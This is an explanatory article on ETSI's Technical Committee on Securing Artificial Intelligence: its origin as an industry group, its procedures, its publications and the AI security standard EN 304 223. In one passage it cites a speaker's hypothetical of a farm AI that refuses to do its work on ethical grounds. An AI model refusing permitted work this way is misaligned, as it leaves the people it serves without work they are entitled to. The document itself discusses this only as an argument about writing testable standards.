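# ETSI's Technical Committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence (TC SAI) and its conversion from an industry group

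## Why ETSI turned its AI security group into a Technical Committee

The Technical Committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence (TC SAI) writes standards on the security of AI systems for ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. It first met in December 2023. For the previous four years, ETSI did this work in an Industry Specification Group (ISG), a temporary group that a few members can set up around one technology. ETSI made the change because its rules bar ISGs from working on standards that the European Commission requests. It expected such requests under several new EU laws, and the first it named was the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

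### ETSI and the European standards system

ETSI is a non-profit association under French law, with headquarters in Sophia Antipolis in the south of France. Its members are organisations such as equipment makers, network operators, government departments, universities and consultancies. ETSI (2019) reported more than 850 members from 65 countries. Under the statutes in version 45 of its rulebook, the Directives (ETSI, 2022), full members come from the area of CEPT, the European conference of postal and telecommunications administrations, and organisations from elsewhere can become Associate members. Both kinds of member can vote and send their own delegates to the groups that draft standards. *Origins of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI)* (2023) lists this direct participation among ETSI's distinguishing features, along with the unusual role that national standards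 bodies play in it.

ETSI's *The role we have in Europe* explains that EU law recognises three European standardisation organisations, ETSI, CEN and CENELEC. CENELEC covers electrical engineering and CEN covers most other sectors. EU product laws usually set requirements in general terms. The Commission then issues a standardisation request, a formal decision asking one or more of the three organisations to work out the technical detail.

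ETSI documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but some carry much more weight than others. The Group Report and the Group Specification, the two types an ISG can produce, carry the least. The ISG approves them under its own procedures, and ETSI's Secretariat publishes them within thirty days if they meet the drafting rules. A Technical Committee can produce close counterparts without a national vote: the Technical Report (TR), which provides information, and the Technical Specification (TS), which sets requirements.

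A European Standard (EN) does need one. Once an EN is adopted, the national standards bodies have by default three months to announce it, then six more to publish it as their own and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

A harmonised standard is a European Standard that one of the three bodies writes in response to a standardisation request, so that companies and authorities can apply an EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a manufacturer's product that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

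ETSI had recently seen how much the difference between a European Standard and a harmonised one can matter. In a March 2024 report to CEPT's Electronic Communications Committee, ETSI described the case of EN 303 645, its security standard for connected consumer devices. Japan and India had adopted it as a national standard, and an international certification scheme used it worldwide. Yet the Commission could not cite it under the cybersecurity provisions of the Radio Equipment Directive, because it had addressed its request for standards to CEN and CENELEC only.

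### The industry group, 2019 to 2023

ETSI announced the Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI) on 1 October 2019, and the group first met on 23 October. Its founding members included BT, Huawei, Telefónica, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and Cadzow Communications. In January 2020, the group appointed Alex Leadbeater of BT as its chair, with vice-chairs from the NCSC and Huawei (ETSI, 2020).

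The group aimed to protect AI systems from attack, protect other systems from attackers who use AI, and use AI to improve defences. It began with three documents. One would define AI threats and how they differ from threats to conventional systems. Another would rank the threats and recommend actions. The third would look at where training data comes from and how to protect its integrity, since tampering with data was already a proven way to attack an AI system.

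The ranking of threats, or "problem statement", came out first. According to Electronic Specifier's *Report paves the way for first world standards in securing AI*, it examined confidentiality, integrity and availability at each stage of the machine learning lifecycle, and touched on bias and ethics. The threat definitions were set out as an ontology, a structured map of how attackers, threats and assets relate. Cybersecurity Magazine's *Finding the butterfly* notes that the map treats AI as both a target and an agent of attack. A later report covered the role of hardware.

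In 2023, its last year, the group published four more Group Reports. ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023* lists their subjects: how designers can make AI decisions explainable and open to inspection, how to secure the computing platform an AI system runs on, deepfakes, and a framework for proof-of-concept trials. A Group Specification and five other reports were still in draft at the end of the year.

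This was mostly material for others to build on. As late as July 2023, ETSI (2023) described the group's role as guidance, meant to give the standards community a common understanding of threats from and to AI. But the ambition had already grown by February, when ETSI (2023) announced the election of a new chair, Scott Cadzow of Cadzow Communications, who wanted the group to become the EU's centre of excellence on the subject. The same announcement mentioned the challenges the coming AI Act posed for standardisation.

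### What an ISG may not do

The obstacle was in clause 3.1 of ETSI's Technical Working Procedures, the part of the Directives that governs how groups operate. Version 48, dated 1 December 2023, allows any four Full or Associate members, or applicants for either status, to ask the Director-General for an Industry Specification Group (ISG) (ETSI, 2023). The ISG manages its own programme but may validate only Group Reports and Group Specifications. It "shall not deal with activities mandated by EC/EFTA", meaning the European Commission and the European Free Trade Association. (ETSI still uses "mandate", an older word for a standardisation request.) It also "should not deal with issues such as health, safety, environment, public interest", or with the basic legal and economic interests of consumers.

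ETSI announced the conversion in October, six weeks before version 48 of the Directives came into force, so version 47, from June 2023, still applied. The rule was the same in both versions. Version 45, from June 2022, has both restrictions in the same words, and ETSI's history of the Directives lists no amendment to clause 3.1 in version 47 or version 48.

The clause gives no reason for the ban. A plausible one is that harmonised standards carry legal weight, and the companies that set up an ISG have too much control over it. EU law has moved further in this direction by requiring, since July 2023, that a group of national standards bodies within ETSI make the decisions on accepting requests and on the resulting work items, or drafting projects. The ban is older than this requirement, so it can't have come from it, but an ISG creates its own work items and so became an even worse fit for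 work on harmonised standards.

When ETSI (2023) announced the new committee on 17 October 2023, it cited only this rule. It explained that ISGs cannot take on activities covered by a Commission request, whereas a Technical Committee can contribute to requests directly. Its examples were the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act (on the security of products with digital elements) and NIS2, the EU's directive on the cybersecurity of essential services. The headline mentioned only the AI Act. As the EN 303 645 case shows, a Technical Committee can contribute this way only if the Commission sends ETSI a request, and for the AI Act the Commission had already turned to CEN and CENELEC.

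The softer restriction, on safety and the public interest, probably mattered too, although ETSI did not mention it. In its October announcement, ETSI promised standards to ensure that AI is "secure, safe, societally relevant, and suitable", and referred to protecting people whom AI-generated content might target. An ISG doing this work would have spent much of its time on subjects it was advised to avoid under its own rules.

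The rule explains why an ISG could not do the work, but not why ETSI needed a new committee when it could have moved the work to TC CYBER, its existing Technical Committee for cybersecurity. Scope may be part of the reason. In its March 2024 report, ETSI noted that TC SAI deals with general security threats "not limited to cybersecurity", and that the committee was expected to coordinate with TC CYBER to avoid overlap.

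According to the ETSI activity report, the ISG's members agreed to the transfer partly because they recognised that standards for AI would be needed "for some time". An ISG is poorly suited to long-term work because its first term lasts at most two years, and the Director-General can extend it by at most two years at a time. Two full terms from ISG SAI's first meeting would have run out in late October 2023, within a week of the announcement. ETSI did not give this as a reason, and the group carried on until December, so the timing may be a coincidence.

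### The transfer, on paper and in practice

ETSI has had a procedure for moving work from an ISG to a Technical Committee since April 2017. Clause 3.2.3 sets out the steps:

1. The ISG, the committee or both propose the transfer to the Director-General.
2. The committee makes sure that its terms of reference cover the ISG's technical area, and proposes a revision if they don't. It can also propose a working group to house the ISG's activity.
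3. The committee, in consultation with the ISG, identifies the work items it needs in order to continue the work. The ISG decides which of its own items to finish before it closes and which to stop.
4. The committee or the ISG submits the proposal to the Director-General for endorsement, and the Director-General submits it to the Board for approval.
5. The Director-General guides both groups through a transition, and encourages and helps participants from outside ETSI to become members.
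6. The Director-General closes the ISG as soon as the transition is complete. Before closure, the ISG must see that each of its work items has either reached publication or stopped, and must propose a group to maintain its documents where they need it.

ETSI took several of these steps. The ISG's members agreed to the move and the Board approved it; in the words of the March 2024 report, the Board "transformed" the ISG into a committee. ETSI (2023) reported that TC SAI had held its kick-off meeting on 4 December, elected Scott Cadzow as chair and adopted 11 work items. So the new committee kept the ISG's chair and took over its work programme.

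Cadzow (2024) dated the meeting to 4 and 5 December in *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)*. Cadzow's 2025 slides gave 3 and 4 December, which looks like a mistake because 3 December was a Sunday and ETSI's announcement at the time agrees with the 2024 account. According to another set of Cadzow's slides, the committee left three vice-chair posts to be filled at its second meeting, in February 2024.

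It is less clear how ETSI handled steps 2 and 3, which call for a committee that already exists. TC SAI did not meet until weeks after ETSI had announced it, so it could not have checked its own terms of reference or chosen work items before the Board gave its approval. The clause allows the ISG to make the proposal alone, and the committee adopted the work items afterwards, at its first meeting. ETSI's announcements and its activity report leave out who drafted the terms of reference and when the Board made its decision.

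The Directives also offer a possible route outside clause 3.2.3. If an ISG closes and no existing group has taken charge of its documents, four members can propose a new Technical Group to develop the technology further. ETSI may have combined the two provisions or read clause 3.2.3 loosely, and nothing suggests that anyone objected.

The group's documents took longer to move to the committee than its people did. To take over a Group Report, a committee has to open a new work item, adopt the full text as a stable draft, revise it and approve the result. If the changes are purely editorial, the chair can send the text straight to the Secretariat for publication. Otherwise, it goes through the normal adoption procedure for the new type of document, which can be any type up to a European Standard. The old version stays public unless the committee proposes to withdraw it.

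According to Cadzow, the committee had twelve items by February 2024, nine inherited from the ISG and three new. It had already published one of the inherited items, a report on collaborative AI. The new items were a survey of organisations and initiatives in AI security, a set of critical security controls, and a comparison of existing work with the AI Act to find the gaps. More ISG material, including drafts on privacy and security testing, was still pending.

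The new status allowed TC SAI to publish Technical Specifications, which can set requirements. Its first covered the security framework for AI computing platforms, a subject the ISG had addressed in a Group Report.

### What changed for participants

| | Industry Specification Group | Technical Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Group Reports and Group Specifications only | Technical Reports and Specifications, ETSI Guides and Standards, European Standards |
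| Lifespan | Up to two years, renewable for up to two years at a time | Standing, with no fixed term |
| Taking part | ETSI members; non-members who sign a participant agreement and pay any meeting fee | ETSI members; other organisations normally have to join first |
| Voting on the group's own decisions | Full and Associate members | Full and Associate members |
| Commission requests | Barred | Allowed, if the Commission addresses the request to ETSI |

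The conversion made participation harder for organisations outside ETSI. A company or university could take part in an ISG without joining the institute. It had to sign an agreement that bound it to ETSI's patent policy and pay a fee for plenary meetings if the Director-General set one. To take part in a Technical Committee, it has to become a member and pay a membership contribution. This is presumably why the transfer procedure requires the Director-General to help such participants join.

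When the Industry Specification Group (ISG) became a Technical Committee, non-members lost their place in the group and its discussions, but no formal power, because they had never had a vote in an ISG. The founders lost nothing, because only members and applicants for membership can found an ISG. Organisations from outside Europe could still join as Associate members. ETSI has also made it easier for its own members to join ISGs. Since the end of 2022, any Full or Associate member can do so without signing a separate agreement.

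The latest revision of the Directives, from September 2026, changed the clauses on creating, extending and closing ISGs (ETSI, 2026). Its list of changes does not include clause 3.1, which contains the ban on requested work, or clause 3.2.3, on transfers to a Technical Committee.

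## What TC SAI is charged with doing

TC SAI's main task is to write technical specifications that reduce threats from AI and threats to AI. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public standards portal, Portail Qualité, quotes the scope from the committee's terms of reference. That scope covers threats "arising from the deployment of AI" and threats to AI systems from other AI systems or conventional sources. For example, a phishing campaign that uses AI to write its emails is a threat from AI, while tampering with a model's training data is a threat to AI.

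In the short to medium term, the committee has to concentrate on machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It also has to give ETSI and its stakeholders guidance on wider developments. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) explains a similar choice. ETSI dealt only with "weak AI", software that performs specific, predefined reasoning tasks, because it judged that anything close to "independent sentience" was probably decades away. That category was already a poor fit in 2025 for chatbots that could answer questions on almost any subject, but the committee's near-term focus includes them because they are products of machine learning.

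ETSI's web page *TC SAI* adds that the committee advises and assists all ETSI groups on securing AI, makes sure that ETSI develops appropriate standards for it, and responds to EU policy requests. This last duty results from the conversion more than the others do. In February 2024, Cadzow wanted the committee to be the "gravitational well" for this work across ETSI, with general guidance for everyone and more specific guidance for industries that adopt AI. By then the committee had written to the ETSI committees for cybersecurity, transport, health and testing to propose working together. It had also approached JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

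### From three aims to four

TC SAI kept the ISG's three aims of securing AI, countering threats from it and using it in defence, in almost the same wording as Digital Watch's *ETSI establishes specification group on securing AI*. The committee added a fourth aim, "societal security and safety aspects of the use and application of AI".

The addition matches how the committee interprets its name. According to Cadzow, the "S" in SAI means AI has to be secure, safe, societal and suitable. The terms of reference use the phrase "societally responsible" to describe AI, which gives some idea of what "societal" means. Cadzow's slides don't explain "suitable", and ETSI has since dropped the word from its summary of the committee's goals.

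ETSI has not said why it added the societal aim. The change of status probably made this easier by lifting the softer restriction on ISGs, though the ISG had already addressed societal issues as a sideline. *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2023), one of its last reports, was partly about the effects of regulation on "ethics and misuse".

### The boundary with TC CYBER

TC CYBER's remit is broad enough to include most of what TC SAI does. ETSI's *Terms of Reference (ToR) for Technical Committee (TC) Cyber Security (CYBER)* makes it the institute's centre of expertise in cybersecurity. Like TC SAI, it advises all ETSI groups and answers policy requests, but its subject is cybersecurity and "security in broad sense in the ICT sector". It works on the security of infrastructure, devices, services and protocols, and on mechanisms to protect privacy. Its terms of reference do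 not mention AI, but AI systems are also ICT systems, so a request about their cybersecurity could reasonably go to either committee.

In practice, TC CYBER supplies general methods and TC SAI adapts them to AI. *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025) described TC CYBER's work as baseline controls and methods, and TC SAI as a bridge between AI and cybersecurity.

The threat ontology, for example, starts from TC CYBER's method of risk analysis, in which a threat agent attacks a weakness in a system to exploit a vulnerability. ETSI then fits attacks on AI into TC CYBER's existing categories, so data poisoning becomes a form of information corruption. ETSI also explains that AI differs because once a model has learned from malicious data, the effect is extremely hard to undo without substantial retraining.

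The boundary with TC CYBER is clearest for the societal aim, much of which falls outside cybersecurity, and least clear where AI is used as a defensive tool, because TC CYBER also covers security tools and techniques. ETSI says TC SAI works with other committees on subjects including the use of AI in cybersecurity.

### The work programme

The table below lists the committee's main documents up to June 2026. "Inherited" means the work began in the ISG, as a published report or a draft.

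| Document | Subject | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 104 031 | Collaborative AI | February 2024 | Inherited |
| TR 104 032 | Traceability of AI models | February 2024 | Inherited |
| TR 104 067 | Framework for proofs of concept | April 2024 | Inherited |
| TR 104 225 | Privacy | April 2024 | Inherited |
| TR 104 062 | Deepfakes | July 2024 | Inherited |
| TR 104 066 | Security testing of AI | July 2024 | Inherited |
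| TR 104 222 | Ways to mitigate threats | July 2024 | Inherited |
| TR 104 048 | Security of the data supply chain | January 2025 | Inherited; ISG report of August 2021 |
| TR 104 221 | Problem statement | January 2025 | Inherited; ISG report of December 2020 |
| TS 104 050 | Threat ontology | March 2025 | Inherited |
| TS 104 224 | Explicability and transparency | March 2025 | Inherited; ISG report of March 2023 |
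| TR 104 051 | AI in the telecoms sector | By May 2025 | Inherited |
| TR 104 029 | Survey of AI security organisations | Draft of December 2024, updated regularly | New |
| TR 104 030 | Critical security controls for AI | By May 2025 | New |
| TS 104 223 | Baseline cybersecurity requirements | April 2025 | New |
| TR 104 128 | Guide to the baseline requirements | By May 2025 | New |
| TR 104 065 | AI Act gap analysis | May 2025 | New |
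| EN 304 223 | European Standard on the baseline requirements | January 2026 | New |
| TR 104 159 | Harm from generative AI | January 2026 | New |
| TS 104 158-1 and 158-2 | AI incident reporting | March 2026 | New |
| TS 104 033 | Security of AI computing platforms | May 2026 | Inherited; ISG report of February 2023 |

ETSI (2026) described the specification for computing platforms as a security baseline for platforms where developers train and run AI models. It was an early work item, but it came out more than a year after both the threat ontology and the explicability specification.

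Cadzow counted 16 publications by May 2025. A year later, the catalogue in iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC* listed 17 but omitted the report on generative AI, the two parts on incident reporting and the platform specification. These four bring the total to at least 21 by June 2026, not counting the survey of organisations, which the committee keeps updating. Fourteen of the 21 are Technical Reports, although the terms of reference give priority to specifications.

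Some of the reports may still become specifications. In May 2025, Cadzow listed a proposal to turn the privacy report into a specification, with requirements on the "right to be forgotten" and on preventing anyone from recovering data that a developer has removed from an AI system. Another proposal was for a report on functional safety, meaning whether AI products keep working safely in use.

Cadzow was still chair in June 2026, when Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* quoted him in that role. A leaflet that ETSI wrote before it approved the European Standard lists George Sharkov, Alec Brusilovsky and Li Tieyan as vice-chairs.

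### Explaining what an AI system does

The explicability specification, TS 104 224, sets out what designers should document so that others can understand an AI system and check how it reached a result. ETSI (2025) covers both the system's documentation, which it calls "static explicability", and the evidence the system collects while it runs.

ETSI requires the documentation to state the system's purpose and the role of AI in achieving it, in terms a layperson can follow. For each data source, the documentation must record where the data comes from, how the designer verifies that the source is authentic, and what the data is for. It must also identify who is liable for correcting errors. ETSI "strongly recommends", but does not require, an account of how the designer assessed data quality, including any bias.

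The documentation for a running system has to identify which events it logs, and each log record has to show what triggered the event. The record should also include the time and the software, hardware and data involved. ETSI does not ask for a detailed record of every decision, because this could overload the system.

The designer also has to publish the system's expected accuracy. ETSI recommends two measures:

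- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

In ETSI's example, a system looks for dogs in a picture of twelve dogs and ten cats. It labels eight animals as dogs, but three of them are cats. Its precision is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its recall is 5/12, or about 42%. The designer chooses the measure and the level of accuracy to promise, so a poor system can comply if its documentation states its performance accurately.

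### Reporting AI incidents

Several organisations already collect reports of AI incidents, but in incompatible formats. The first part of the incident reporting series, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), defines a shared directory format for finding these collections, while the reports stay in the collections.

Each entry has five mandatory fields: the format version, the type of resource, its name and address, and a contact. Two optional fields cover access restrictions and other details. The resource can be a collection of incidents, a technical specification, supporting information or another directory. Because directories can link to one another, any organisation can run its own and copy entries from others without a central authority. ETSI took this design from the Global CVE system, a decentralised way of identifying software vulnerabilities.

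Part 2 provides a common form for the incident reports, based on work by the OECD. A planned Part 3 will cover security. ETSI split the series because people working on AI safety turned out to need different information from those working on AI security.

The definition of an incident covers injury, damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and harm to communities or the environment. The framework also has a legal use. ETSI quotes the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, within ten if someone has died, and within two in the most widespread or disruptive cases.

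Part 1 still looks unfinished in places. Its machine-readable version of the format contains placeholders and is missing a comma and a closing bracket, so software could not load it as printed.

### The argument for leaving out ethics

Cadzow's slide about the four meanings of "S" includes the note "Not ethics". He bases this on ETSI's guide to writing standards, under which a requirement should be necessary, unambiguous, complete, precise, well structured, consistent with other requirements, and testable. He doubts that anyone could write an ethical requirement that meets all seven criteria. The hardest to meet are that a requirement should have only one possible reading and that there should be an obvious way to show compliance.

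One of Cadzow's examples is an AI system that runs a milking shed. If it applied human ethics to the cows, it might object to separating calves from their mothers and refuse to work. People have long disagreed about whether that would be right, so a tester would have no agreed basis for passing or failing the system. He noted in 2025 that the AI Act seeks ethical AI but that ethics cannot be reduced to "simple binary right/wrong answers".

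The committee's own work supports part of this argument. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026) lists four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. But the committee had already written requirements for explicability, and an auditor can check many of them, such as the requirement that the documentation name each data source. ETSI also applies four of Cadzow's seven criteria to the statement of a system's purpose.

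It managed this by requiring disclosure and mostly leaving the ethical judgement to others. If a recruitment system filters candidates by a personal characteristic, the documentation should reveal it. The designer then has to explain the filter as part of the system's purpose or remove it. The specification does not settle whether the filter is fair.

Deepfakes are a harder case. The committee's 2024 report on them covers techniques and threats, according to KIOS's *Certification and evaluation*. In the generative AI report, ETSI points out that detecting synthetic content is not enough, because someone also has to decide whether its maker meant to mislead or cause harm. A fake video of a politician may be satire, which a filter can fail to recognise. Cadzow thinks a standard cannot specify this kind of judgement. The committee still described practical measures, such as filters, labels and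 ways to remove harmful images, in a Technical Report, which sets no requirements and so does not have to meet his criteria.

The same report contains the kind of language that Cadzow warned about. It quotes another ETSI specification, TS 104 119, which says that AI systems "shall operate equitably" and mitigate "unjustifiable bias". ETSI uses "shall" for requirements, but the text gives no test for when bias is unjustifiable. Cadzow's argument is a good reason to keep such wording out of the committee's own requirements, but a weaker reason to keep ethics out of its work altogether. In its leaflet on the committee, ETSI promises standards for the "safe, ethical deployment of AI systems".

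## How TC SAI produced a European Standard

EN 304 223, the committee's first European Standard, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The text began as a British government code of practice. TC SAI published it as a Technical Specification in April 2025, and national standards organisations approved it as a European Standard in December. The old industry group could have published it only as a Group Specification.

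### Two approval procedures

ETSI uses the EN Approval Process (ENAP), its ordinary procedure, for European Standards that its members propose, and the Standardisation Request deliverables Approval Process (SRdAP) for those the Commission requests. EN 304 223 went through ENAP. Version 53 of the ETSI Directives, in force since September 2026, describes both procedures.

In both, the Technical Committee approves a final draft, the Secretariat checks it against ETSI's drafting rules, and ETSI opens a public enquiry and a vote at the same time. Each country's national standards organisation consults nationally, then submits its comments and, if eligible, its vote. European organisations that represent consumers, small businesses, workers and the environment can comment but not vote.

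| | ENAP | SRdAP |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | At least four ETSI members | The Commission, if the national bodies accept its request |
| Who comments | National standards organisations from the CEPT area, and the European stakeholder organisations | The same |
| Who votes | National standards organisations, but only EU and EFTA votes decide the result | National standards bodies from the European Economic Area (EEA) |
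| Enquiry and first vote | 84 days | 84 days |
| Second vote, if needed | 28 days | 28 days, if the national bodies agree to hold one |
| Majority | 71% of the weighted votes cast | 71% of the weighted votes cast |

A "no" vote must include reasons, and a "yes" vote can't include technical comments, meaning comments that would add, remove or change a provision. If ETSI receives even one technical comment, it ignores the result of the vote and the committee meets to discuss the comments. Minor changes can go to a second vote. If the changes are substantial, the work either stops or is redrafted and goes through the whole procedure again. A consumer organisation with no vote can therefore force a second round, but it can't block the standard.

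The SRdAP adds steps at the start and end of the process. When a request arrives, the national bodies have 25 days to vote on accepting it, and they later approve the work items the committee creates in response. After publication, ETSI and the Commission jointly assess whether the standard fulfils the request, and the Commission makes a final check before citing the standard in the Official Journal.

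### How the votes add up

Each country's vote has a weight between 3 and 29. France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom have 29 each, Poland and Spain 27, and the smallest countries, such as Malta and Iceland, 3. A country can vote only if its government or its standards organisation contributes to ETSI's budget.

The 40 countries on ETSI's list have 421 votes between them. Of these, 343 belong to EU and EFTA countries, and under ENAP only those count towards the result. If the standard passes, it also applies in any other country that voted for it.

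Suppose that every EU and EFTA country votes on a draft. It needs 71% of 343, which is 243.5, so 244 votes in favour.

- If France, Germany and Italy vote against, the draft has 256 votes in favour, or 74.6%, and passes.
- If Belgium (12 votes) joins them, it has 244 votes, or 71.1%, and just passes.
- If the Netherlands (13 votes) joins them instead of Belgium, it has 243 votes, or 70.8%, and fails.

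Abstentions can also cause a draft to fail because they do not count as votes cast. If France, Germany and Italy vote against and Poland and Spain abstain, the draft gets 202 of the 289 votes cast, or 69.9%, and fails. Explicit abstentions still count towards the minimum turnout of 50%.

The outcome can be different for a requested standard. Switzerland belongs to EFTA but not to the EEA, so its 10 votes don't count and the total falls to 333. If France, Germany, Italy and Belgium voted against, the draft would have 234 votes, or 70.3%, and would fail.

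Under either procedure, the United Kingdom's 29 votes do not help a standard pass in the EU. The UK government wrote the source text of EN 304 223, but under these rules the UK could decide only whether the standard would apply in the UK.

### Why requested standards have their own procedure

The separate procedure follows from Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which amended the EU's law on standardisation. Under the regulation, only national standards bodies can decide whether to accept a request, which work items to open in response, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. These bodies can come from the EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, 30 countries in total (ETSI, 2023).

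The EU wanted to limit the influence of companies, especially those from outside Europe, on standards that support its laws. In its February 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the bodies that represent all of a country's interested parties.

ETSI's voting weights make that possible. In most decisions that members make directly, a company with more than €8 billion in annual turnover from electronic communications has 29 votes, as many as the government of a country with a GDP above €800 billion. A university or small company has three. Associate members from outside Europe can also vote in most of these decisions. However, a multinational can't multiply its votes through subsidiaries, because ETSI currently counts only one vote per corporate group.

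ETSI presents its broad membership as a strength. When it announced EN 304 223, ETSI (2026) described itself as "open and inclusive" and as a source of standards that apply globally. This is a reasonable case for letting foreign companies help write standards, but the Commission complained about who makes the decisions.

ETSI's defenders could also point out that national organisations already had the final vote on European Standards before the regulation. The regulation had more effect on the earlier decisions about whether to accept requests and open work items. Companies still write the drafts in the Technical Committees, and a national organisation that wants a different text has to send comments to the committee.

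### From British code to European Standard

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the code in January 2025 after a public call for views. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, respondents wanted more help implementing it. The department therefore commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft.

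DSIT planned to submit the code to ETSI as the basis for TS 104 223 and the guide as the basis for TR 104 128. It also promised to update the British versions to match what ETSI published. By going through ETSI, the British government could turn a voluntary national code into a standard for the EU, even though it no longer had a say in EU law.

The first step was quick because a Technical Specification doesn't need a national vote. ETSI (2025) announced TS 104 223 on 23 April, less than three months after the British code came out.

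National organisations then had from 8 September to 8 December 2025 to comment and vote on the draft European Standard. That was 91 days, close to the 90 that ETSI's 2023 guide allowed. ETSI adopted the standard on the day the vote closed. A technical comment would normally have led to a second vote, so probably nobody asked for a change to the requirements.

The requirements seem to have changed very little. The first ten principles have the same wording in the specification and the European Standard, and both documents have 72 provisions (ETSI, 2025). The main change was to the status of the references. The specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (ETSI, 2025), listed 21 outside documents as "necessary" for applying it, including a draft from the US standards agency NIST, a beta version of OpenAI's framework for handling dangerous capabilities, and material from Google, Cisco,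 Amazon and Nvidia.

In the European Standard, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), all 21 cited documents are background reading that companies don't have to follow to comply. This was an improvement because a company can now find every requirement in one document, and a supplier's white paper can't become part of a European Standard by reference. ETSI also added a pointer to a planned document on conformance, TS 104 216, and moved or reworded some of the introductory text.

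Some mistakes remained after the enquiry. A provision on protecting sensitive data refers readers to the clause on supply chains for details, and the next provision refers them to the clause on infrastructure for details on open-source software. These references appear to be swapped. ETSI also explains that it defined end-users as a group because "the voluntary Code" places expectations on others to protect them. This phrase presumably means the British code, which the standard never names.

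### National adoption

Under ETSI's default timetable, national standards organisations had until 31 March 2026 to announce the standard, and until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting one. They could adopt it by publishing either an identical text, translated if they wished, or a notice endorsing the standard, with details of where to find it.

Estonia and Slovenia were much faster. The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) says the national version is valid from 31 December 2025. Slovenia published its version on 6 January 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). Both dates are earlier than ETSI's announcement on 14 January. The Estonian entry does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation, as one would expect for a standard that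 the Commission did not request.

National adoption is weak evidence of demand, because the organisations have to adopt the standard whether or not any company wants to use it. The deadlines do not apply to companies, for which the standard remains voluntary. A better sign of interest is that Britain still planned to align its code with the European Standard, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* by the British technology trade association techUK.

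### What the standard contains

The standard covers AI systems that organisations intend to deploy, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research. It has 13 principles in five phases of a system's life, and each principle has numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall".

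| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Threat and risk management; 4. Human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Secure development | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing | 31 | 22 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with users | 5 | 4 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates; 12. Monitoring | 8 | 3 |
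| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

Most of the requirements therefore apply before anyone uses the system. Only one of the five provisions on human responsibility is a requirement (a "shall"), and it applies only where an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk. Otherwise, building in the means for human oversight is a recommendation.

ETSI assigns duties to several roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the data and who may use it. One organisation can have more than one role. End-users have one duty, to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access. A fifth group, "affected entities", has no duties. ETSI defines it as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, which probably means indirectly affected.

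The supply chain principle is one of the strictest, with a "shall" in all six provisions. Suppose that a company adapts a free, poorly documented language model to answer customers' questions and runs the service itself. It is both a developer and a system operator, so it has to:

1. Follow secure software supply chain processes while it builds the system.
2. Repeat evaluations of the model instead of relying on the results published with it.
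3. Be able to justify its choice of a poorly documented model in writing, for example because no other supplier had one.
4. Assess the risks of using that model and put controls in place to reduce them.
5. Share the written justification with users in an accessible form.
6. Tell users before it updates the model.

Under the second principle, the company also has to carry out a security risk assessment of any external component. But ETSI does not specify which evaluations to repeat or what result would rule a model out, so a company can use a weak model if it explains why and takes precautions.

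### Whether anyone can audit it

Some provisions are easy to check. An auditor can see whether a company has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, keeps an inventory of its AI assets, logs user actions, and has released cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints that let others verify a model file is genuine).

Other requirements leave much more to judgement. Developers and operators have to ensure that a system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but ETSI does not say which attacks or how strong. No current chatbot would meet this requirement if it were taken literally. Developers also have to provide "proportionate" protection for confidential model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Operators can consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when they choose controls, so two companies with the same system could choose very different controls and both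 comply.

The provision on attacks is also a poor requirement by the criteria that Cadzow used to argue against ethical requirements, because it can be read in many ways and there is no obvious way to show compliance. The testing principle has a similar weakness. An auditor can confirm that a developer tested a model as part of a security assessment, but there is no pass mark, and independent testers are only recommended.

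This makes the standard more useful as a checklist for a security team than as a basis for certification. Cadzow went further in ETSI's announcement, saying the work meant organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are "secure by design". Yet according to the standard, AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk after an organisation has applied its controls.

ETSI has two companion documents to make the provisions more concrete. One of them, TR 104 128, builds on the British guide and gives examples of how to implement the provisions. It is a Technical Report, so an auditor can't fail a company for ignoring its examples.

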